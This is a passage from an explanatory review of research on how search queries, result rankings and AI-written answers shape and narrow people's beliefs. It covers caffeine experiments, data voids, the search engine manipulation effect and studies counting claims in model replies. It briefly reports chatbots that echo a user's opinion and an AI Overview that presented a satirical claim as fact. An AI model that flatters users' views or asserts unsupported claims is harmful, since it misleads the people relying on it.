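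The wording of the search alone might have influenced participants, by suggesting an idea or revealing what the researchers expected. To test this, the researchers showed another 251 people the same page of results about caffeine, but told each of them that it came from a search on benefits, on risks or on both. Beliefs did not differ between the groups, which suggests that the pages caused the differences in the main experiments.

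The effect was smaller when people chose which food or drink to search for and the researchers secretly replaced their results with ones about its benefits or risks. Average beliefs were 4.30 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies about 0.35.

Search results can also change what people do. In a laboratory, 346 Dutch undergraduates searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose a caffeinated or decaffeinated energy drink to take home. Of those who had looked up benefits, 52% took the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had looked up risks.

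All these experiments gave everyone a one-sided query or one-sided results, which most people don't get in ordinary life. A study of 751 people came closer to normal searching. They rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then used their own term, and the rest all used "caffeine health benefits and risks". Two people who started one point apart ended an average of 0.64 points apart if they used their own terms, and 0.55 if they used the shared one. For people who started four points apart, that works out to about 2.6 points compared with 2.2.

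The researchers estimate that the slant of people's search terms accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7% of this persistence. People mostly kept their differences for other reasons, perhaps because they trusted different pages or gave new evidence little weight.

This study is more informative about homogenization than the others because it compares how far apart people's beliefs ended up. Everyone who used the shared term got information on both sides, and their beliefs ended up closer together. Leung and Urminsky welcome this because they are concerned about polarization, but showing people more varied material still made their beliefs less varied.

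### Prompting people and broadening the results

People do not seem to correct the tilt on their own. When some participants were asked to run a second search on caffeine, their final beliefs were no less tied to their initial ones than after a single search. But with only 130 participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

In a study of 431 people, those who looked up caffeine's benefits ended 1.67 points more positive about it than those who looked up its risks. The difference shrank to 0.87 when the researchers first asked people to consider how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs. Leung and Urminsky regard this reduction as insufficient. Nearly halving the difference is not trivial, but a sizeable effect remained even with a reminder immediately before the search, and people seldom get such a reminder in ordinary life.

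Changing the results required no effort from the user. On a search engine the researchers built, 770 people looked up how thinking ability changes with age. Some got Google's results for their own term, and others got a mix of positive and negative results without being told. The second group had a more favorable view of aging afterward (3.88 compared with 3.28). In a smaller study of caffeine, the engine alternated results for the user's own term with results for a broad one, and beliefs again became more positive. In both studies, people found the broader results as useful and relevant as the narrow ones.

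These two studies compare average beliefs, so they show that broader results change minds but not that they reduce disagreement. They also don't show that people became better informed. If thinking ability does decline with age in the respects that people had in mind, giving equal space to the opposite view would mislead them. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that on a subject that attracts a lot of misinformation, such as Barack Obama's birthplace, broader results could expose some users to falsehoods they would not otherwise have seen. They also expect weaker effects on politically charged topics, where people resist changing their minds.

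### Queries with little reliable material behind them

The wording of a search matters more where reliable pages are scarce. Researchers call a query a data void when it returns so little credible material that low-quality pages fill the top of the results. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) studied people who were likely to encounter data voids because they were checking whether a recent news story was true.

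In five experiments, participants rated popular articles, with or without first searching for more information. Searching made people more likely to believe articles that professional fact-checkers had judged false or misleading. The increase was 5.7 to 7.1 percentage points in four experiments, including one that used articles three to six months old. It was 10.7 points in the fifth, where the researchers could check that people had searched.

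One experiment asked people to rate the same article before and after searching. Among those who had correctly called it false or misleading, 17.6% switched to calling it true. Among those who had believed it, only 5.8% switched the other way.

The fifth experiment also recorded Google's results. When people searched about a false or misleading article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site, compared with 15% for true articles. Those who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe the article than people who had not searched. This comparison doesn't prove that the results caused the belief, because each person's own search determined what they saw.

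About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address. Of the queries that used a false article's headline or address, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reputable outlets are unlikely to use. Among searches about that article, 63% of those with the full phrase returned an unreliable site, compared with none of those that mentioned famine without "engineered". A person who copies the phrase may not believe the article, so the query's slant comes from the article's author rather than the searcher's prior belief.

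Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories, by 15 points in the fifth experiment, so its overall effect on accuracy depends on which stories they check. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker switched sides, the effect had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies.

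*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a contrary result. After 104 people watched misleading videos about the pandemic and then searched online, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Those viewers were skeptical from the start, and searches about older claims may find more corrections. But Aslett and colleagues still found an increase in belief for articles that were months old, so the age of a claim doesn't fully explain the difference.

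Google has tried to warn people about data voids. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson and Williams (2025) ran 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media, and about 1% brought up a warning banner. Their own models identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as there were banners for low-quality results. The banners for low-quality results stopped appearing in their data in August 2024.

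### What changes when a chatbot answers

People can ask a chatbot a slanted question, just as they can with a search engine. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries on caffeine, gas prices, crime rates or nuclear energy. People's beliefs again leaned in the direction of the query, even though the answers included points from the other side. The answer about caffeine's benefits, for example, included a warning that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat.

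| Topic | Difference in beliefs after Google (standard deviations) | Difference after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The two columns come from different groups of people, so small differences between them mean little. The large drop for nuclear energy may mean that a synthesized answer can soften a very slanted query, but the crime figures go the other way. The participants read answers the researchers had already collected from GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

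More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) asked nine open models about the same facts in different ways, for instance "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a consumer question, correct?" Models with high average accuracy could still have almost no cases in which they answered every version correctly. This is a strict test, since a yes-or-no case has more than 50 versions. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each version right, it would answer all versions correctly in only about 5% of cases with 60 versions. But unlike random errors, errors that follow the direction of the question give people with opposite assumptions opposite answers.

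Even when an AI model answers from retrieved documents, the slant of the question affects how accurate the answer is. For health questions, *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that these answers were correct most often when the question leaned toward the right answer, less often when it was neutral, and least often when it leaned toward the wrong one. This order held across all the models and data sets tested. So a person whose question reflects a mistaken assumption is less likely to get an answer that corrects it.

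People may also put more of their own views into a question when they ask a chatbot than when they use a search engine. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) compared 115 people who researched topics such as universal health care and student debt, some with a list of search results and others with a chatbot built on GPT-4. Both systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The chatbot users asked more questions that favored their existing opinion. In a second experiment, a chatbot that shared the user's opinion made this worse.

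Query tilt therefore carries over from search to AI. People with different hunches can get different answers from the same model, even if it isn't sycophantic, and this works against homogenization. But the effect is probably weak. Most of the search terms Leung and Urminsky collected were neutral, and prior beliefs predicted only a little of the lean in the rest. Chat may strengthen the tilt, but nobody has measured how much the tilt adds to the variety of answers across a population.

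A model can also reduce the effect of a slanted question by answering more broadly than the user asked. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write a question about age and mental ability and put it to one of two chatbots, both based on ChatGPT. One had a hidden instruction to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other had one to give a balanced answer with several perspectives. Both gave answers of about 250 words. Average beliefs were 3.40 after the narrow answer and 3.98 after the broad one, and people rated the two as equally useful. As with the search engines, this is only a change in the average.

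When the researchers tried the AI version of Microsoft's Bing, it turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. But it didn't broaden queries like this consistently, and in a study of 296 people, the narrow search effect for caffeine also appeared on Bing. Google's query fan-out could also broaden an answer if some of its searches looked for opposing views.

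The companies that run these systems therefore influence how much query tilt protects the variety of beliefs. In the caffeine calculation, between-user variety would fall from 1.19 to 1 if a model gave everyone the same balanced answer, but each person would see more of the debate, which would help anyone who had asked only about benefits. On a question with more than two defensible positions, the company's idea of balance would also determine which positions the answer includes. People who hold an omitted position can now find support for it by naming it in a query, but that would be harder if the model always steered back to the same two sides.

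## How strongly does the order of results shape what people read and believe?

The order of search results affects which pages people read, and it may also affect how much they believe what they read, though the evidence for the effect on reading is much stronger. Rank does seem to change opinions too, but probably mostly because people read the top few results, and those results often agree with one another.

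### Where people look and click

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. Results from the sixth or seventh place down, which most students had to scroll to see, got much less attention.

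This pattern alone doesn't show that position causes clicks, because Google tries to put the best page first. The researchers therefore secretly changed the order for some of a second group of 22 students, either swapping Google's top two results or reversing the whole page. None of them suspected anything.

The average click fell at position 2.66 in the normal order and 4.03 in the reversed order. If the students had kept choosing the same pages wherever they appeared, the average on a page of ten links would have moved to about 8.3 (11 − 2.66), so it moved only about a quarter of the way. The groups were tiny, so these figures are rough, but position clearly mattered a great deal. Relevance also mattered, because otherwise the average would not have moved.

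Joachims and colleagues call this preference for top results "trust bias", because students clicked on highly ranked links even after looking at more relevant ones. *In Google we trust*, by an overlapping team (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues), also found that students favored higher links whose summaries were less relevant. When the researchers made the results worse, the students examined them more carefully but still did less well.

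Position also affects whether people find the right answer. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), people took longer and succeeded less often when the page they needed was low on the first page of results, partly because they rarely looked that far down. Success fell more when they were looking for a fact than when they were looking for a particular website. The title of a later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, suggests that trust in Google's ranking may have declined since.

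### Separating position from relevance

Search companies use clicks to judge which pages are good, so they need to know how many clicks a page gets simply for being near the top. A click model estimates this by dividing a click into two events. The user has to examine the result, and then has to find it appealing enough to open:

chance of a click = chance that users examine that rank × chance that the result appeals to them

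Suppose 30% of users click on page A when it is first and 12% when it is third. Since the page is the same, the model implies that users examine third place 40% as often as first (12% / 30%). If 16% of users click on page B in third place, the model predicts that 40% would click on it in first place (16% / 0.4). Page B is therefore more appealing than page A, even though fewer users click on B in third place than on A in first.

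This version assumes that each rank has a fixed chance of being examined. The cascade model, which Nick Craswell and colleagues at Microsoft tested in 2008, drops that assumption. In this model, users read down from the top, click on the first result that appeals to them, and stop, so the clicks a page gets depend on everything above it. Clicks can fall steeply even when all the results are equally good. If each of ten results has a 50% chance of appealing to anyone who reaches it, the first gets clicks from 50% of users, the second from 25% and the third from 12.5%.

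In this simple form, neither model accounts for trust bias. The Cornell students looked at the first two results about equally often but still preferred the first, so a realistic model has to let rank affect how people judge a result as well as whether they look at it.

### How many results a page effectively delivers

The effective number, introduced earlier for positions in a debate, also works for clicks. If each of ten links gets half the clicks of the one above it, the effective number is about 4.0. Readers as a group get as much variety from that page as from four equally popular links.

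Real clicks fall off more slowly. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5% went to the first result, 17.6% to the second, and 91.5% to the first page. A 2015 paper by Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson cites this analysis, and Epstein (2023) reproduced the paper in testimony to the United States Senate. If each result after the second gets about 72% of the clicks of the one before, which fits these totals, the ten links are equivalent to about 6.5 equally popular ones. The number can't be higher than about 7.3, which it would reach if the last eight links divided their clicks equally.

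These averages cover every kind of search, including searches for a particular website, where nearly everyone clicks the first link. People who look up a contested question may spread their clicks more widely.

The effective number of 6.5 describes the variety across all readers, since someone who opens one link reads only one page. If the engine shuffled ten equally good links separately for each user, every link would get the same number of clicks and the effective number would be 10. Showing everyone the same order keeps all ten links on the page but reduces the variety of what people read by about a third.

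### The search engine manipulation effect

Epstein and Robertson tested whether rank can also change political preferences. They built an imitation search engine, Kadoodle, and asked people which candidate they would vote for before and after using it. In the first four experiments, Americans researched Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates in Australia's 2010 election for prime minister. Most of the participants knew almost nothing about either candidate.

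Everyone could spend up to 15 minutes reading the same 30 real web pages, which were spread over five pages of results. One group saw the pages most favorable to Gillard first and those most favorable to Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favored neither.

The largest of these experiments had 2,100 participants recruited online. In each of the two groups shown a slanted ranking, about 45% preferred Gillard before searching. Afterward, 70% of those shown the pro-Gillard order preferred her, compared with 33% of those shown the pro-Abbott order. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and gave them all the same pages, the order must have caused nearly all of this difference.

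The researchers had also put one result favoring the other candidate in third place to disguise the slant, and 91.4% of participants showed no sign of noticing the slant. That figure may overstate how well the disguise worked, because some participants may have noticed the slant without minding it. To avoid prompting them, the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered them.

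The fifth experiment involved 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 national election. Each saw a ranking that favored Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. These voters knew the candidates well and were in the middle of a real campaign, and the effect was much smaller. Each candidate still gained support in the group whose ranking favored him, and a general swing toward one candidate could not have produced that pattern.

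### What the headline percentage counts

Epstein and Robertson summarize their results with a measure they call vote manipulation power. If x people in the slanted groups preferred the candidate at the top of their own ranking before searching, and x′ did so afterward, then:

vote manipulation power = (x′ − x) / x

| Experiment | Preferred the favored candidate before | After | Vote manipulation power | Net change as a share of participants in the slanted groups |
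|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans, Australian election | 701 of 1,400 | 961 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Indian voters, Indian election | 728 of 2,150 | 805 | 10.6% | 3.6% |

The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, argues that this percentage is easy to misread. It is the percentage increase in the favored candidate's support, but the 2015 paper at one point describes it as the proportion of undecided voters whom a ranking can sway. With three candidates, it can exceed 100%. Zweig puts the share of participants in the Indian study whose preference shifted at 2% to 4%, depending on the candidate.

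Zweig is right about the description, but the measure is less misleading for a close race between two candidates. Each voter who switches changes the lead by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. In a group that starts out evenly divided, vote manipulation power therefore equals the change in the lead as a percentage of the group. So the paper's formula for the largest margin that a ranking could overturn gives a sensible answer. It multiplies the share of voters who are online, the share of online voters who are undecided, and vote manipulation power. With values of 80%, 10% and 25%, the result is 2%.

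Two other widely quoted numbers are weaker. According to the abstract, slanted rankings can shift preferences by "20% or more". In the Indian study, the researchers reached 19.8% only after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favored candidate. They argue that a search company would avoid sending slanted rankings to such people. But a company would have to identify them in advance, and the researchers identified them from the outcome.

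The other number, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the large American experiment. They were one of many overlapping groups the researchers examined, and when a study compares enough small groups, some will show large effects by chance.

The drop from 37.1% to 10.6% is more informative than either figure alone. The American participants rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 out of 10, while the Indian voters rated their familiarity with their own at about 8. Even among the Americans, the same measure was 38.7% for people with low familiarity and 19.3% for those with high familiarity. Rank seems to have the most influence over people who have little other information. Most people are in that position when they first look up an unfamiliar disease or a minor local office, though few voters are in a presidential election.

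### Warnings and alternating results

In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, using the 2015 British election. Vote manipulation power was 39.0% without any warning, close to the earlier American result. It fell to 22.1% when people saw a banner naming the candidate the ranking favored, and to 13.8% when each result also had a label naming the candidate it favored. People who saw the labels spent more time on lower-ranked results.

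Among people who got no warning, those who showed that they had noticed the slant in the results moved further toward the favored candidate (67.9%) than those who had not (36.8%). Epstein and Robertson had seen the same pattern in 2015 and suggested that people trust search rankings so much that they take a slant as a sign that the favored candidate is better. But only about 8% of the unwarned participants noticed the slant, and they may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to trust.

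Only an order that alternated between the two candidates prevented the effect completely. The alternating list contained the same 30 pages, but people who read only the first few still saw both sides. A slanted ranking puts one side's pages higher and also fills the first page with them. Either could change people's minds, and the experiments could not separate the two effects.

### Is it the order or the mix of pages people read?

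Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate order effects from exposure effects in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. An order effect occurs if people give more weight to a page because it ranks higher. An exposure effect occurs if they adopt whichever view is more common among the pages they read, regardless of rank. In earlier studies, most results on the first page favored one view, so either effect could have produced the findings.

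In one of those earlier studies, a 2017 laboratory experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, people decided whether medical treatments work. Those who saw search results slanted toward the wrong answer made more wrong decisions than people who had not searched at all, while results slanted toward the right answer helped. One-sided results can therefore do harm outside politics, but the experiment did not show how much of that harm came from the order of the results.

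Draws and colleagues gave 364 people a single page of ten search results, five for and five against a claim such as "obesity is a disease". They all started with mild opinions on their topic. One version mixed the two sides, another put mostly one side at the top, and the most extreme put all five results for one side above the five for the other. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page.

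About 70% of participants changed their opinion by at least one point on a seven-point scale. But in the main test, the average size of the change did not differ significantly between the three versions. In a further analysis, the data were about 8.6 times as likely if ranking made no difference as if it did.

This test was not a good one for detecting a slant. It counted how far people moved but ignored the direction, so a ranking that sent some people up the scale and others down by the same amount would appear to have no effect. Draws and colleagues also reported the direction, as an exploratory analysis:

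| Version of the page | Supporting pages as a share of those opened (supporting side on top / opposing side on top) | Average change in opinion (supporting side on top / opposing side on top) |
|---|---|---|
| Little bias | 53% / 49% | +0.13 / +0.11 |
| Moderate bias | 66% / 44% | +0.21 / +0.04 |
| Extreme bias | 74% / 32% | +0.50 / −0.17 |

As the order became more slanted, people opened more pages from the side listed first, and their opinions moved apart. With the extreme ranking, opinions differed by 0.67 points, about half a standard deviation. So the study does not show that order is harmless on a balanced page.

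The simplest reading of these results is that rank changes beliefs mainly by changing what people read. The larger the share of supporting pages people opened, the more supportive they became (a correlation of 0.34). Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from both sides, which side had been on top made no detectable difference. That group is too small to rule out a modest order effect, and the correlation doesn't prove cause because people chose what to open.

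This would explain why alternating the results worked so well in the British election experiment, and why the effect was larger in Epstein's experiments, where a person could read the whole first page and find almost nothing from the other side.

### How well the experiments represent real searches

Using these imitation engines differs from searching Google at home. Participants in all of these experiments were told to research a question that someone else had chosen, and in the 2017 study they could not change the query. A voter at home can type another query, ask a friend or stop reading. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, reply that their engine also lacked Google's answer boxes and search suggestions, which, according to Epstein's other research, move opinions further when they share the slant of the results. This answers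 only part of the objection, because outside information could still weaken the effect of a slant, and the smaller effect among Indian voters suggests that it does.

A harder problem is that most of these experiments used an extreme slant. The researchers sorted pages from most to least favorable to one side, which real search engines do not do. Epstein and Li argue that any useful ranking will still favor some view, because it has to put something first. That is true of many open-ended questions, such as whether fracking is safe. But the difference between the moderate and extreme versions in the Draws study suggests that a first page with six results on one side and four on the other would probably have a much smaller effect than a page entirely on one side.

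The experiments also don't show how long the changes last. The researchers asked people their opinions immediately after the search, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the effect might be temporary. They speculated that hundreds of exposures over a campaign would make it stable and stronger. Repetition might do that, but people who search repeatedly also have more chances to come across opposing pages. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) notes that researchers still know little about how people's existing biases affect their attitudes over sessions with several queries.

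Epstein and Li extended the original design to 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on their assigned topic. The number who took the side the rankings favored rose by 25.0% on whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous (from 124 to 155 of the 246 people shown slanted rankings), 30.9% on fracking, and 17.8% on whether people are born gay. The paper came out in 2024 but used data from March 2016, so it offers little evidence on whether people have since become warier of search results. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)* applied the same measure to the order of YouTube videos about two Australian candidates and found a 51.5% increase in its first experiment.

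A study by another group, *From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026), suggests that strong opinions limit the effect. It reused the extreme and mixed rankings from the Draws study with 483 people. Opinions changed more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether mobile phone radiation is safe, than on abortion, gun control and immigration. This fits the findings on familiarity, but the participants also read an AI overview and listened to an AI-generated podcast, so the study does not isolate the effect of rank.

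None of this shows that a search engine has decided an election. Epstein nevertheless wrote in ProMarket that Google "has likely been determining" the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The claim appears to be based on how many elections are close enough for a slanted ranking to change the result, since the 2015 paper reports that nearly 25% of national elections are won by less than 3%. For Google to have determined those outcomes, its results would also have had to favor one side in each election, and enough undecided voters would have had to read and act on them. The experiments show that a slanted ranking could matter in a close race, which is a good reason to monitor rankings during elections, but they provide no evidence about what Google showed voters.

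### When a shared order narrows opinion

These experiments were designed to measure persuasion, but some of their data also show how the variety of opinion changed. In the large American experiment, the effective number of preferences in the pro-Gillard group fell from 1.99 before the search, close to the maximum of 2, to 1.84 afterward. It fell from 1.99 to 1.88 in the pro-Abbott group and barely changed in the control group, from 2.00 to 1.99.

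If everyone had used one engine with either slant, opinion would have become less varied. But the two slanted groups combined were still divided almost evenly, 717 to 683. Two engines with opposite slants and equal audiences would therefore have preserved the variety of opinion in the population, even though each narrowed it among its own users.

Showing everyone the same order of results can also make opinion more varied, if that order favors a less popular view. In India, a ranking that favored Gandhi, who was in third place, raised the effective number of choices from 2.55 to 2.63. A ranking that favored Modi, who was already well ahead, reduced it from 2.64 to 2.53. These changes are small, and the experiment was not designed to test them, but the same arithmetic applies generally, so promoting the most popular view usually concentrates opinion.

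Concentration can start with what people read, even when the results page is perfectly balanced. In the Draws study's extreme ranking, two positions were equally common, but the effective number of positions among the pages people opened was about 1.8. The drop from 2 is modest, partly because participants had to spend two minutes on the page and clicked further down than people usually do.

In the audit of Google by Hannak and colleagues, the links at the top of the page, which get the most clicks, differed least from one user to another. Because search rankings depend partly on how popular websites are, the pages that everyone sees first may often favor the view that is already most popular. None of these experiments measured how often that happens.

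## Does one written answer carry less variety than a page of links?

When a language model merges ten pages about rent control into one answer, the system, not the reader, selects the sources and sets how much space each view gets. Recent studies mostly find that AI answers draw on less varied material than search results do. It is harder to tell whether someone who reads an AI answer sees fewer views than someone who searches, because people read very little of what a search engine finds.

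### How synthesis can lose variety

An assistant that relies on retrieval can use only the pages it fetches. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) compared the sources used in Google's ordinary search results, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They found 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters, The New York Times and Nature, that appeared in both search results and Overviews but never among Gemini's sources. All 21 block Google-Extended, a crawler setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of Gemini without affecting their place in search.

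A written answer can carry less variety than a page of links even when it cites as many sources, because the model merges them into a few paragraphs and disagreements between them can disappear. Overviews cited 9.2 sources on average and Gemini 9.7, compared with 8.8 links on an ordinary results page. Hours before a boxing match, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua". The Overview named Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one supported this, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. On a page of links, most readers would have noticed that the other sources described a fight that had not happened yet.

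Models also favor likely text, which narrows an answer even without retrieval. Suppose 60% of the relevant training text blames high rents on a shortage of homes, 30% on investors and 10% on rising incomes. The effective number of explanations is then about 2.5. Many systems use top-p sampling, which limits each step to the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 90%. If a model picked whole explanations this way, the first two would reach the 90% and the third would never appear, leaving an effective number of 1.9. Real models pick tokens, and one reply can list several explanations, so the loss is less clear-cut, but a claim that depends on unlikely words is at a similar disadvantage.

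Training on human ratings may have the same effect. Developers often build a reward model, which predicts which replies people will prefer, and then adjust the language model to score well on it. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on sets of essays about the same public debates. Among essays by human writers, both reward models usually favored arguments that several writers shared over arguments that only one writer made. One did so in 74.7% of debates and the other in 67.0%.

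Shared arguments may be better on average. A separate evaluator of reasoning quality also favored them, in 62.0% of debates. Kim and colleagues did not train a language model on any of these scores, so we can only infer that such preferences make chatbots' answers less varied. But training applies the preference many thousands of times, so even a mild one could have a large effect.

Finally, an answer that includes several views still presents them in one voice. A landlords' association and a tenants' union write differently about rent caps, and someone who visits both websites can see who wants what. A single written answer may give each position one sentence in the same neutral tone, and the reader may not learn who holds it or how strongly.

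### How synthesis can add variety

A results page offers many more links than most people open. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 for *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They found that participants clicked on a search result in 15% of visits to results pages without an AI Overview, but only 8% of visits to pages with one. Participants clicked on a source cited in the Overview in about 1% of visits to pages that had one.

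The study was observational, so it can't show that Overviews caused the drop. Google shows Overviews mostly for longer queries and for questions, which may attract fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query and for how often each person tended to click, but they could not control for other factors, such as whether the question had a one-line answer. They also identified the pages with Overviews by repeating the searches in April, so they probably misclassified some pages.

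The 15% click rate without an Overview matters as much as the drop to 8% with one. In the other 85% of visits without an Overview, people saw at most the titles and short extracts on the page. Those who did click usually read one publisher's account at a time. For such readers, an answer that describes several positions could be an improvement.

Suppose four links each argue for a different policy on city rents, and readers divide equally among them. An AI answer could replace this with something better or worse:

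| What people read | Positions per reader | Between-user variety | Total variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person opens one of the four links | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Everyone reads one answer that covers all four policies | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Everyone reads one answer that covers two policies | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row, each reader sees twice as many positions as in the first row, but two of the four positions no longer reach anyone. Synthesis can therefore show each person more positions even as the population as a whole sees fewer.

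Overviews also bring in pages the ordinary results leave out. Grossman and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.18 between an Overview's sources and the links on the same page, or fewer than three shared links out of about nine. Two runs of the same search overlapped far more, so random variation can't explain this. The Overview and the links together lead to about 15 different pages, compared with about nine for the links alone. People rarely open the extra pages, but the model can use them in the text people read.

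### Counting the claims in 1.7 million replies

*Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison so far, and it counts claims instead of links. The researchers asked 27 models, released between 2023 and 2025, about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, marriage, the Falklands War and K-pop. The models came from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT). To imitate different people asking about the same subject, the researchers inserted each topic into 200 prompts taken from real ChatGPT conversations. The models answered with and without retrieval, producing 1.7 million replies.

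Another language model split these replies into 69.5 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped the claims by meaning, putting two claims together if each implied the other, a test called mutual entailment. This catches differences that a simple comparison of wording misses. For example, "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and the same sentence with "not" added score 0.94 on a standard similarity measure, where identical sentences score 1. But neither implies the other, so they go into separate groups.

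The grouping was good, but an automated check found that about 14% of the claims left ungrouped belonged in an existing group, which makes the material look more varied than it is. This error may exaggerate the variety of search results more than that of model answers, because many authors will word the same fact in more ways than one model does.

For each topic, Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims with the entropy formula. This number depends on how much text the researchers collect. Two hundred replies may include nearly everything a repetitive model would ever write on a topic, but only a small part of what a varied one would. So they estimated the coverage of each sample, meaning the share of a source's total output that falls into groups the sample already contains:

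coverage = 1 − (f₁ / n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

Here n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of groups with only one claim, and f₂ is the number with exactly two. If 1,000 claims include 200 groups of one and 50 groups of two, coverage is about 80%, so roughly one in five further claims would be new. For each topic, the researchers randomly removed claims from the better-covered models until every model matched the lowest coverage.

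The researchers compared the models with the full text of the top Google results for each topic's name. Coverage for search was usually below 20%, lower than for the models, and they had no more pages to raise it with, so the scores for search are lower bounds.

| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model without retrieval | 940 |
| Average model with retrieval | 1,596 |
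| Top 20 Google results | 2,333 |
| GPT-5, the most varied model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

No model was as varied as the top 40 results, and the average model without retrieval had less than a third of their variety. In its headline comparison, the paper describes GPT-5 as at least 18.6% less diverse than search. University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) gives the figure as 18.7%. Both use the wrong base, because they divide the difference of 489 claims by GPT-5's total of 2,621. Dividing by search's total of 3,110 shows that GPT-5 was 15.7% less varied than search.

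### What forty pages can and can't be compared with

The result depends on how many search results the researchers count, which is a bigger problem than the percentage. GPT-5 scored higher than the top 20 results but lower than the top 40. It would presumably have scored much higher than the ten links on a typical first page.

A searcher can open all forty pages, but hardly anyone reads that much about K-pop in one sitting. The median page was 2,100 tokens long, so forty of them come to about 84,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. Few clicks go beyond the first page of results, so the later results that make search more varied than GPT-5 add little to what people read.

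In another respect, the comparison is unfair to search. Wright and colleagues gave each model 200 prompts per topic but Google only one query, such as "democracy". Two hundred people searching in their own words would find many pages beyond those forty.

The scores also measure total variety, not the variety one reader sees. The 2,621 for GPT-5 covers all its replies on a topic, while an average reply contained about 40 claims. The researchers limited replies to the length of the median web page, so one reply and one page may well contain similar numbers of claims. The lower total suggests that two people who read different GPT-5 replies have more in common than two people who open different search results. But people who search tend to open the same few results, so the difference between the two groups is probably smaller than the scores imply.

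A high score for variety isn't always good, because false claims count as much as true ones. A model that invented facts at random would score high.

### What makes some models more varied than others

Retrieval raised the average score by about 70%, from 940 to 1,596, which is encouraging for assistants that search the web. But the researchers shuffled the relevant paragraphs so that different prompts would draw on different material. An assistant that fetched the same top results for everyone would probably gain less.

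Retrieval also added more variety for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for most others. Models tended to gain more where the search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73 across 12 countries and a set of general topics). Retrieval can only add variety that exists in the pages it fetches, and Wright and colleagues ran all their searches from the United States.

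Smaller models gave more varied answers than larger ones. Small models scored 219 claims higher than medium-sized ones, and large models scored 186 lower. The researchers suggest that large models memorize more of their training text and so concentrate on the most likely claims. Mistakes may also explain part of the difference, since small models usually make more of them and each distinct mistake adds to the count.

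Newer models were more varied in three of the four families, most sharply in Google's Gemma 3 and in GPT-5. The Qwen models hardly changed, and the largest Llama models became less varied. GPT-5 was the newest OpenAI model in the study, and if the trend has continued, its successors may already be more varied than the top 40 search results. The finding that every model is less varied than search is therefore less likely to last than the findings about retrieval.

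The variety that models offer leans toward English-language knowledge. Wright and colleagues matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles about each country's people and events, in English and in the local language. In five of the eight countries they compared, the claims reflected significantly more of the English articles than of the local ones. The difference was not significant in the other three, and the claims did not reflect more of the local articles in any country. The prompts were all in English, so someone who asks in Portuguese about Brazilian history may get a different mix.

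### Variety inside a single Overview

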